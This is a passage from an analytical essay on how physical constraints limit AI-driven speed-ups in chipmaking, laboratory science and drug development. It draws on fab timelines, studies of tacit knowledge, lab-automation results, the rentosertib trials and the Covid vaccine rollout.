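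Suppliers also need to believe they will still have customers when a new factory opens. Before TSMC set its 2026 budget, then $52 billion to $56 billion, Wei spent much of three or four months asking customers, and their customers, whether their demand was real. He said he was "very nervous" because a mistake would be a disaster for the company. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they had the money to pay.

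An AI could write a demand forecast in minutes, but a forecast doesn't oblige anyone to buy chips in 2029. ASML's customers are willing to build faster partly because they have been securing long-term commitments from their own customers. A wealthy company could speed up a supply chain by promising to pay for unused capacity, which takes money and trust more than thought or materials.

Access to data is a similar limit. To improve a factory, an AI needs to know what is happening in it, but much of that information is hard to get. Some companies still keep test results on paper or as scans of handwritten forms. At others, each machine records its every movement but stores the records only on itself, so the team running one tool may be unable to see what happened on the tool used in the previous step.

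Semiconductor companies are particularly secretive because competitors could learn a lot from process settings or images of unfinished chips. Some companies keep whole facilities disconnected from the internet. A software supplier may have to satisfy several departments with contradictory security rules. One large company required would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything. Employees may also refuse access for private reasons, such as expecting the new software to make their work look bad.

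Once the supplier has the data, somebody has to work out what they mean. Two identical columns of numbers might be duplicates from one sensor, or they might come from two sensors that agreed only because an engineer had switched off a certain setting that day. You can't tell which from the numbers alone, so someone has to ask a person who knows the machine. Early language models were disappointing at this kind of data cleaning. Current ones are probably far better and can ask the right person the right question, but they still need that person to answer.

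This is a real limit, but it is easier to overcome than a shortage of EUV machines. Senior executives can overrule an obstructive manager in an afternoon. TSMC owns its data and can run models on its own computers, so the problem is worst for outsiders, like the university researcher who couldn't send a fab's design files to a model in the cloud. A new fab could record everything in one format from its first day.

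Very capable AI might not need the cooperation of existing manufacturers, because it could learn from published research and run its own experiments. I find this more plausible in chemistry or biology, where a useful experiment can be small, than in advanced chips, where a newcomer would lack existing manufacturers' records of what went wrong on their last million wafers.

### How much urgency can achieve

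People who expect rapid gains can reply that all these schedules come from companies working without much pressure to hurry, and that companies build much faster when they have to. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia AI chips, in 122 days, and doubled the number of chips in another 92. Projects of that size had usually taken years.

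This was a remarkable achievement, and it shows that customary schedules contain a lot of slack. But xAI started with an empty factory building, and its chips were designed by Nvidia and made in TSMC's existing fabs. When the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, xAI brought in mobile gas turbines that others had built. Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can assemble available parts very quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the world can produce those parts, and the chips that went to Memphis were unavailable to other buyers.

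The Second World War is a better comparison, because governments then had to expand production itself. American shipyards took about eight months to build the first Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo vessel, but the average later fell to around six weeks. One yard built a ship in under five days, partly for publicity, after preparing large sections in advance. The yards had a proven design, a large steel industry behind them and thousands of ships to practise on. The government could also move steel from civilian products to warships, which meant civilian manufacturers had to wait.

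Complex products took longer even in wartime. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, and the plant did not reach full output, one aircraft an hour, until 1944. That took about three years, the lower end of Wei's range for a fab, even though Ford was among the best mass producers in the world and money was hardly an obstacle.

Urgency seems to help most with repeated work on a settled design, or when the difficult components already exist. An advanced fab is closer to Willow Run than to a Liberty ship. But if companies built a hundred identical fabs, the later ones might be much cheaper and faster to build. TSMC is moving slightly in that direction. Observer reports that it has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development worldwide. It held a groundbreaking ceremony for another plant in Arizona on December 4, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC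 investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. TSMC says its planned investment in the state has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion since 2020.

TSMC also expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027. This growth starts from a small base, since the process only entered volume production in late 2025 and brought in 8 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC began preparing for the process years before the current rush.

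Musk is now testing how much urgency can speed up chipmaking. His companies Tesla and SpaceX are developing Terafab, a chip factory project in Texas that became public in early 2026. They aim to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028. Volume production would then start two to three years after the announcement, about as long as Wei says an experienced company needs for construction alone. Musk has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the dates.

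If Terafab meets them with its own staff, I'd take it as strong evidence that a newcomer can shorten even this kind of project. The result will be harder to interpret if TSMC gets involved. The two companies have discussed working together, but Wei says TSMC would have to operate any fab it takes part in, and Musk says Terafab will run its own.

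## Hands-on skill and unwritten know-how

Terafab can buy many of the machines that TSMC uses, but it can't buy the experience that TSMC's engineers have gained over years of running them. Much of what those engineers have learned is tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An AI could pick up some unwritten knowledge by asking the right person or working it out, but if the knowledge can't be written down, the AI will have to learn it from practice, either its own or other people's.

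### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

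Collins never met anyone who had built the laser from written sources alone, though there was plenty to read and several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had a working one, through visits, phone calls or longer stays. Visitors often went home, failed, and had to call again. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

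One British laboratory received equations for the shape of its laser's metal electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

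But one sentence saying that the shape doesn't have to be exact would supply the missing information in this case. Some of the other gaps arose because scientists left details out of their papers to stay ahead of rivals. One scientist claimed to have told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Sometimes the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant.

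The study therefore shows that the papers of the time weren't enough, but leaves open whether some other document could have been. Collins did not rule out success from published sources, and he acknowledged that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

He also made the more ambitious claim that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state. Even in algebra, nobody teaches pupils that x means the same thing whether it is chalked on a board or printed in a book. Language models have since learned to use x correctly without anyone listing such rules. A machine that learns from examples can evidently pick up some things that people can't put into words.

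Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. Collins (2001) attributed at least part of this delay to tacit knowledge, which he divided into five kinds. The table adds an example of each and a way a learner, human or AI, might acquire it.

| Why the knowledge doesn't get across | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The expert keeps it back | Visitors see only part of the apparatus | Payment or permission |
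| The expert doesn't realise the learner needs it | The electrodes can be rough | A conversation |
| Words can't convey it, but a demonstration can | What healthy cells look like | Pictures or video |
| Nobody yet knows that it matters | The transformer | Measurements and experiments |
| People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically | Practice, or a great many examples |

Only the last kind is close to the popular idea of a skill that nobody could ever write down.

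### Know-how in nuclear weapons laboratories

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied nuclear weapons design, a field where insiders had far better written records. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*. The interviews covered how designers work, but not secret details of their designs.

The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics. Designers said they still needed judgement to know when to trust the results. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put all this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Workers in the production plants also learned to fill gaps in specifications that were never quite complete.

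The failed textbook is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "too dynamic" suggests that the knowledge kept changing, not that nobody could write it down. An AI that attended every design review and saw every test result could keep its notes up to date. As MacKenzie says, the designers also had an interest in stressing their own judgement, because some of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

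The history of the atomic bomb provides a second kind of evidence. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project. Missing know-how does not explain all of the Soviet delay, since the Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war.

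These programmes still succeeded, and most countries that built such weapons had little personal help from those that had done it before. They had to re-create the missing know-how by trial and error, which took time. MacKenzie adds that people on a later project already know the task is possible and can borrow skills from related industries.

The American project also shows that estimates of practical work based on theory can be far too low. The first staffing plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

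### Novices with and without AI

If much of a job's know-how is unwritten, an AI trained on text should help less with laboratory work than with exams. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners do real laboratory work.

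The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used to carry genes into cells.

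| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The second narrowly misses statistical significance (P = 0.059). The third is statistically significant, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

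The trial can't rule out a useful benefit, because so few people finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

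The researchers expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that video can convey some of what Collins's physicists had to learn in person. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong pieces or materials for it. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

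*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice. This is a problem of ordinary, written knowledge, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A new trial with these models might well find a larger benefit, though correct advice helps only people who can carry it out.

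Skilled users may also gain more than beginners, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. But companies so far report little benefit in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living cells. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, described in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 percent in the wet lab.

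Better ways of giving advice might change this. Most of the scientists in design sessions for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted an assistant that waits until someone asks it a question, but such an assistant can't warn people about mistakes they haven't noticed. LabOS, a system from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, watches through a camera in smart glasses and interrupts when, for instance, a pipette touches the bench. A citizen journalist claimed on the Korean site OhmyNews that within a week, complete beginners using LabOS produced data that a supervisor couldn't distinguish from an experienced researcher's. The supervisor was one of the system's creators, and the article doesn't give the number of beginners, so the claim needs an independent trial.

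### Moravec's paradox

Even with better instructions, a person still has to do the work by hand, and building a machine to do it is a separate problem. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play board games like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This pattern, in which physical tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, is called Moravec's paradox.

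The usual explanation is that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People don't notice how much their brains do when they pick up a cup. A second explanation is the supply of data, since the internet holds an enormous amount of text but hardly any record of how hard a technician presses when fitting a seal.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds the paradox into a model of economic growth. In its worked example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work, and the world's computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Computers could then do all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92 years.

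The gap depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would fall from 92 years to 27. If physical work also needed only a thousand times as much computing as mental work, it would fall to 13. Bara calls the inputs rough estimates and doesn't test them against the performance of real robots. Many current robot-control models run on a single graphics card, which suggests that suitable training data are scarcer than computing power.

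### What robots can do

Robots have welded cars and carried silicon wafers for decades, in places where engineers can make every part arrive in the same position. Work that varies is harder for robots. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure described an eleven-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, with a target of placing over 99 percent correctly. At exactly 99 percent, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift still makes ten mistakes that someone has to deal with.

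Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99 percent of the time, it completes the repair 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes only 36 percent of repairs. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again does better, as long as the mistake hasn't ruined the part.

Physical Intelligence, a startup that trains general-purpose models for robots, reported in November 2025 that letting its robots learn from their own attempts had more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved their failures. Performance across many different tasks was much worse. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household jobs, the winning team earned about 26 percent of the available points. These results are a year old and robots have probably improved since, but installing chipmaking tools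 is more like doing the 50 varied jobs than like making espresso.

Laboratory robots avoid much of this difficulty because engineers can fit the experiment to the machine. In a project by Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins, and an automated laboratory carried them out. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the problem and set the limits. During the project, the Ginkgo team also improved the DNA template and cell extract used in the reactions. This kind of automation is better suited to a test that a laboratory repeats thousands of times than to a technique that someone is trying for the first time.

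### Recording and copying skill

People who expect rapid gains can reply that AI can learn tacit knowledge by watching people work, without anyone writing it down. If 1,000 technicians wore cameras for a working year of 2,000 hours each, they would record two million hours of practice, or about 25 full careers. A human apprentice learns from a few experts and eventually retires with the skill, whereas the owner of a robot that has learned a skill can copy its software to every similar robot overnight.

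Some experimental evidence supports this argument by showing that skill can transfer to some extent even between different machines. In 2023, more than 20 institutions pooled records from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled records succeeded about 50 percent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

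Video doesn't record how firmly a hand grips, and no camera in 1970 would have revealed that a laser's transformer mattered. Sensors in gloves and tools could capture some of this, if somebody thought to install them. Collins came to think that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of his work. The weapons designers' judgement was partly shared in this way, since senior colleagues argued over every proposal before it went ahead. A recording of one designer at a desk would leave out most of that shared judgement, though recordings of the meetings might not.

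Chipmakers guard their data closely and are unlikely to let a supplier film their engineers for a year, so any pooling would probably happen inside large companies first. TSMC, which has thousands of experienced engineers, would gain more from pooling than a newcomer like Terafab.

Recording a skill works only when somebody already has it. In 1968 only one laboratory in the world could operate a TEA laser, and its staff were still learning why it worked. If an AI designs a new kind of transistor, there will be no experienced technicians to film, and people or robots will have to acquire the know-how by trial and error. Copying that know-how could then save the next factory most of the five or ten years that a weapons designer needed to learn the job, provided it has robots able to do the work, but the first factory would gain much less.

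## Physical experiments and trials

Trial and error takes time even for someone with all the necessary skill. A chemist who has mixed thousands of battery fluids still has to charge and discharge a battery hundreds of times to find out how long it lasts with a new one. AI could greatly speed this up where it can work out the answer without the test, which is possible in some cases. In others it can't, because the existing data don't contain the answer, a simulation would need measurements that nobody has made, or the effect takes time to appear.

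Suppose hospital records show that patients with badly scarred lungs have high levels of a certain protein. The protein may cause the scarring, or the scarring may make cells produce the protein. If both explanations fit the records equally well, an AI couldn't tell from the records which is right, however long it studied them. Blocking the protein in some animals might settle the question in months. *Who's Working On It*, a LessWrong post on AI-controlled experiments, similarly argues that experiments reveal causes, while existing data often reveal only correlations.

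Simulation can replace many experiments when scientists know the underlying laws, but a crash simulation is only as accurate as the measurements of how the steel bends and tears. In chemistry, the equations for electrons determine in principle how any material behaves. Solving them exactly takes too much computation for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations and check them against real samples. AI can find better approximations, but chemists need to check those against real samples too.

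Engineers can sometimes speed up slow effects, though doctors can't do anything similar to a patient. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. A part that runs 60°C hotter than usual would therefore age about 64 times as fast, and a year of wear would take less than six days. This works only if the part fails in the same way at both temperatures.

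### The four costs of experiments

How long a set of experiments takes depends on how many there are, how long each one lasts, how many can run at once, and how many must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result.

A laboratory running 1,000 independent tests that last a week each would need one week with 1,000 test rigs, ten weeks with 100, and about 19 years with one. If each test depends on the result of the previous one, even ten tests take ten weeks, regardless of the number of rigs.

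| Cost | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Number of experiments | Choose better ones, or simulate first |
| Length of each | Speed up the effect, or find an early sign of it |
| Limited room to run them at once | Buy more equipment, or make each test smaller |
| Number that must follow one another | Prepare tests for several possible results in advance |

Clever planning can help a lot with the last of these. Suppose one of a thousand bottles is contaminated, and a test for contamination takes a week. A technician could mix drops from half the bottles, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the bad bottle. That takes ten tests in a row, or ten weeks.

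A better plan gives every bottle a different ten-digit label made of 0s and 1s. The technician prepares ten mixtures at once. The first contains a sample from every bottle whose label has a 1 as its first digit, the second from every bottle whose label has a 1 as its second digit, and so on. After a week, the technician reads the ten results in order, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, to get the label of the bad bottle.

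Thought alone has cut the time from ten weeks to one. But even the cleverest AI couldn't guarantee an answer from nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns and there are 1,000 bottles. The plan also requires all the mixtures to be ready on the first day. That kind of preparation isn't always possible in engineering. For example, a company can't test how long a new alloy lasts until it has found a way to make it.

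### Rentosertib, from computer to patients

Many steps in drug development must happen in sequence. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It also used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

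The approximate dates of the earlier stages come from Insilico's announcements over the years.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Choice of target to finished molecule (2019 to early 2021) | 18 months |
| Finished molecule to start of Phase 1 (early 2022) | 12 months |
| Start of Phase 1 to first Phase 2a patient (mid-2023) | 16 months |
| First Phase 2a patient to results (late 2024) | 17 months |
| Phase 2a results to first Phase 3 patient (September 2026) | 22 months |
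| Phase 3 to approval | 3 to 4 years expected |

The project has taken about seven years so far and will take ten or eleven in total if all goes well. AI contributed most to the first stage, which often takes drug companies three or four years. AI may therefore have saved about two years out of twelve or thirteen, which is valuable to patients but far short of a tenfold speed-up.

The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients in four groups. The main result was the change in how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, the group that took 60 milligrams once a day had gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while the placebo group had lost 20.3. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

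According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the rentosertib trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how much breathing capacity patients lose in a year, so an AI could not get that result in a month, however intelligent it was.

The lead investigator expects three to four years between the start of Phase 3 and approval, and treatment takes only one of them. Recruitment, analysis and review take up much of the rest. If the 47 hospitals recruit a total of 20 patients a month, enrolment takes 16 months and the last patient finishes treatment after 28. If AI searched medical records and doubled the rate of recruitment, the last patient would finish after 20 months.

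There may be even more time to save in the 22 months between the two trials. That gap is longer than the two treatment periods combined, and planning, fundraising and talks with regulators presumably filled much of it. An AI could also look for an early sign, such as a change in the blood after a month, that predicts how a patient's lungs will be after a year. But researchers would have to follow patients for a year to confirm that the sign works, so later drugs would benefit more than the first.

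### Self-driving laboratories

Materials and cells in a dish are easier to work with than patients, and AI can sometimes run the whole cycle of experiments on them. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and AI chooses the next ones. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and identify the product from how it scatters X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

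Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all the products, including two that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. The most common problem was disorder, in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random. This often happens in real materials, but the computer predictions gave each element its own positions. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. Ordered and disordered crystals can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had not properly ruled out the known materials.

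Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, Chemistry World reported. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in an *Author Correction* to the *Nature* paper that "new" had meant new to the prediction software and not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, stood by 36 of 40 identifications and called the other four inconclusive. The team has therefore withdrawn the claim of novelty but still disagrees with its critics about what most of the samples were.

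The robots did the physical work quickly. The trouble was in predicting the materials and interpreting the results, which are mostly mental tasks, so better AI may fix much of it. But where X-rays can't distinguish two materials, someone has to make a different measurement.

By mid-2026 the A-Lab was running cycles of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* That figure covers making and measuring samples, and it doesn't mean the lab finds useful materials 100 times as often. The robots also can't always recover from a jammed rack or a spill. When that happens at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

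GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in a project that illustrates the four costs. The project aimed to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a cost of $422 per gram, 40 percent below the previous best of $698. They count 29,527 different mixtures over six months, fewer than the 36,000 in OpenAI's announcement.

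The mixtures were tested in six successive rounds. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds of reactions would take five days if all the reactions in a round ran at once. Other work took about six months. This included getting 480 plates of samples through shared machines, and people also had to order chemicals that GPT-5 had requested and change solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. More equipment and quicker deliveries could have made the project much faster with the same AI.

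It is also hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's ideas. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the model set the record within three rounds and two months of getting web access and the paper describing the previous best. But the Ginkgo team had just improved the DNA and the cell extract, and performance jumped in the same round. The result covers only one protein.

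Other claims are harder to check. Lila Sciences, a startup, says its AI helped develop an experimental cancer treatment at about 1 percent of the cost of the leading effort, but the evidence is the company's own case study. Roche, the Swiss drug company, said more modestly in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Most scientists don't have a self-driving laboratory. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

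About 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many keen users of AI. The survey also relied on people's own estimates of the time they saved, which are often too high.

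Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Checking an AI's prediction of what a protein does, for example, takes laboratory work. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), published in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he did not expect the burden of checking to disappear as models improve, because replication and clinical tests are central to science.

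One would expect a growing backlog if ideas became easier to produce but experiments didn't become easier to run. The backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down. It could even help, since a laboratory can choose a better idea from a hundred than from five. But this depends on the quality of the ideas, which the survey didn't measure. About half of the scientists also said that AI was pushing them towards safer projects.

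Scientists may also not have tried AI much on the later stages yet. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

### Choosing better experiments

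People who expect rapid gains can reply that a cleverer scientist needs fewer experiments. If one candidate drug in a hundred works and a laboratory can test ten a week, it will take about ten weeks on average to find one that works. If AI proposes better candidates, so that one in ten works, the average falls to about a week and a half. A laboratory that could test a thousand candidates at once would take a week either way, so better candidates would save it money but not time.

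Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes some encouraging cases. In one, Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to establish a success rate, and results in cells may not hold in patients, but choosing better drugs to test would reduce the number of experiments.

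The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés asked Co-Scientist the same question. Two days later it gave five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Having that idea at the start could have saved them years, but Penadés knew it was correct only because his team had already done the experiments.

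A good idea must also be feasible for the laboratory that will test it. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system's misunderstanding of the question. According to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), it then produced 108 strategies overnight and rejected all but one, which was the opposite of what the laboratory had been considering. Weeks later, Pertl asked again for strategies that would fit within the time and budget of a doctorate, and the system found no viable hypothesis.

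The idea may still have been good, and a rich company could perhaps test it. This suggests that AI will help most where there is money and equipment to follow its advice. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing what to pursue by its plausibility, its cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. AI can help estimate all three, though the best experiment may still take a year.

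### Simulation and the example of protein structure

Simulation can sometimes replace experiments, not just reduce their number. The strongest example is protein structure. To find a protein's shape, biologists usually had to grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays at it, which could take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, can often predict the shape accurately within minutes. By 2022 its developers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of them shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

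Demis Hassabis, one of the winners, has described this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", as quoted in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The figure comes from multiplying roughly 200 million proteins by five years each. But nobody would have spent five years on most of those proteins, so the figure greatly overstates how much faster biology became.

AlphaFold also needed experiments first. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years and put in a public database. Brad Ringeisen, who directs a genome-editing institute in California, told Scientific American that this carefully curated data made AlphaFold work, and that medicine needs something similar for human disease. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields with strong existing data. Similarly,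 chip designers can trust their simulations because fabs measure their transistors very carefully and share the results.

AI may remove an experimental step almost completely where such data exist. Otherwise, someone has to collect them, which could take years even with robots. A simulation may also resolve only one of several questions. AlphaFold could predict the shape of TNIK, but not whether a patient who takes a drug against it for a year will breathe more easily.

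### Smaller tests and more of them

Laboratories can also shrink each test so that more fit in the same space. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, uses plates about the size of an index card with 1,536 wells, each holding a separate experiment. Its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, photographing cells after different treatments. Recursion has several drug candidates in clinical trials, but those trials still take as long as it takes to treat and observe patients.

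Results from a tiny well don't always hold in other containers. In the GPT-5 project, the cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but 0.29 in plates with 384 wells. The tubes and wells held the same volume of liquid, and the difference probably came from how much oxygen reached it. An engineer who relied only on the plates could reject a mixture that works well at full size, or choose one that doesn't.

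Noah Smith argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion) that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, since anyone with more chips can run more AI researchers, and that these can study many questions in parallel. The thinking can be done in parallel, but each question may need its own furnaces, mice or patients. If AI produced a hundred promising drugs for the disease that rentosertib treats, and each needed a 320-patient trial, hospitals would have to find 32,000 patients.

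Automated laboratories can help more with experiments that use furnaces than with those that use mice. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that robots can still do only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that animals make automation much harder. The equipment is also expensive. A Ginkgo system that opened at an American national laboratory in December 2025 cost $47 million.

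A laboratory can sometimes go much faster by removing the waits between experiments. Capable, a startup in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that it did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. He concludes that the speed-up didn't come from AI. That seems mostly right, though fast experiments are more useful to a company whose AI can design the next molecule overnight.

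### The Covid vaccines

The Covid vaccines show how fast a trial can go when governments and companies make it a priority. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March. A trial with 30,000 people began in late July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after the design was finished. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time between the genome's publication and authorisation.

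Those two days depended on years of earlier work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape, and Moderna had spent a decade developing a way to deliver genetic instructions to cells. AI might have shortened that research considerably.

Even 340 days was far faster than the previous record for a new vaccine, which was about four years. Companies normally finish one phase of testing before they pay for the next. This time they overlapped the phases, and governments paid for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been thrown away. Regulators also put the vaccines ahead of other work and began reviewing data before the trials ended.

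Widespread infection during the pandemic sped up vaccine trials, because researchers could measure protection only after enough volunteers had caught Covid in their ordinary lives. In Moderna's trial, 196 people fell ill, 185 on the placebo and 11 on the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 94 percent of cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed about 300,000 volunteers to get the same evidence in the same time.

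Researchers could have finished sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, which would have needed far fewer people. Most governments would not allow this while doctors had no reliable treatment, so the delay was partly an ethical choice.

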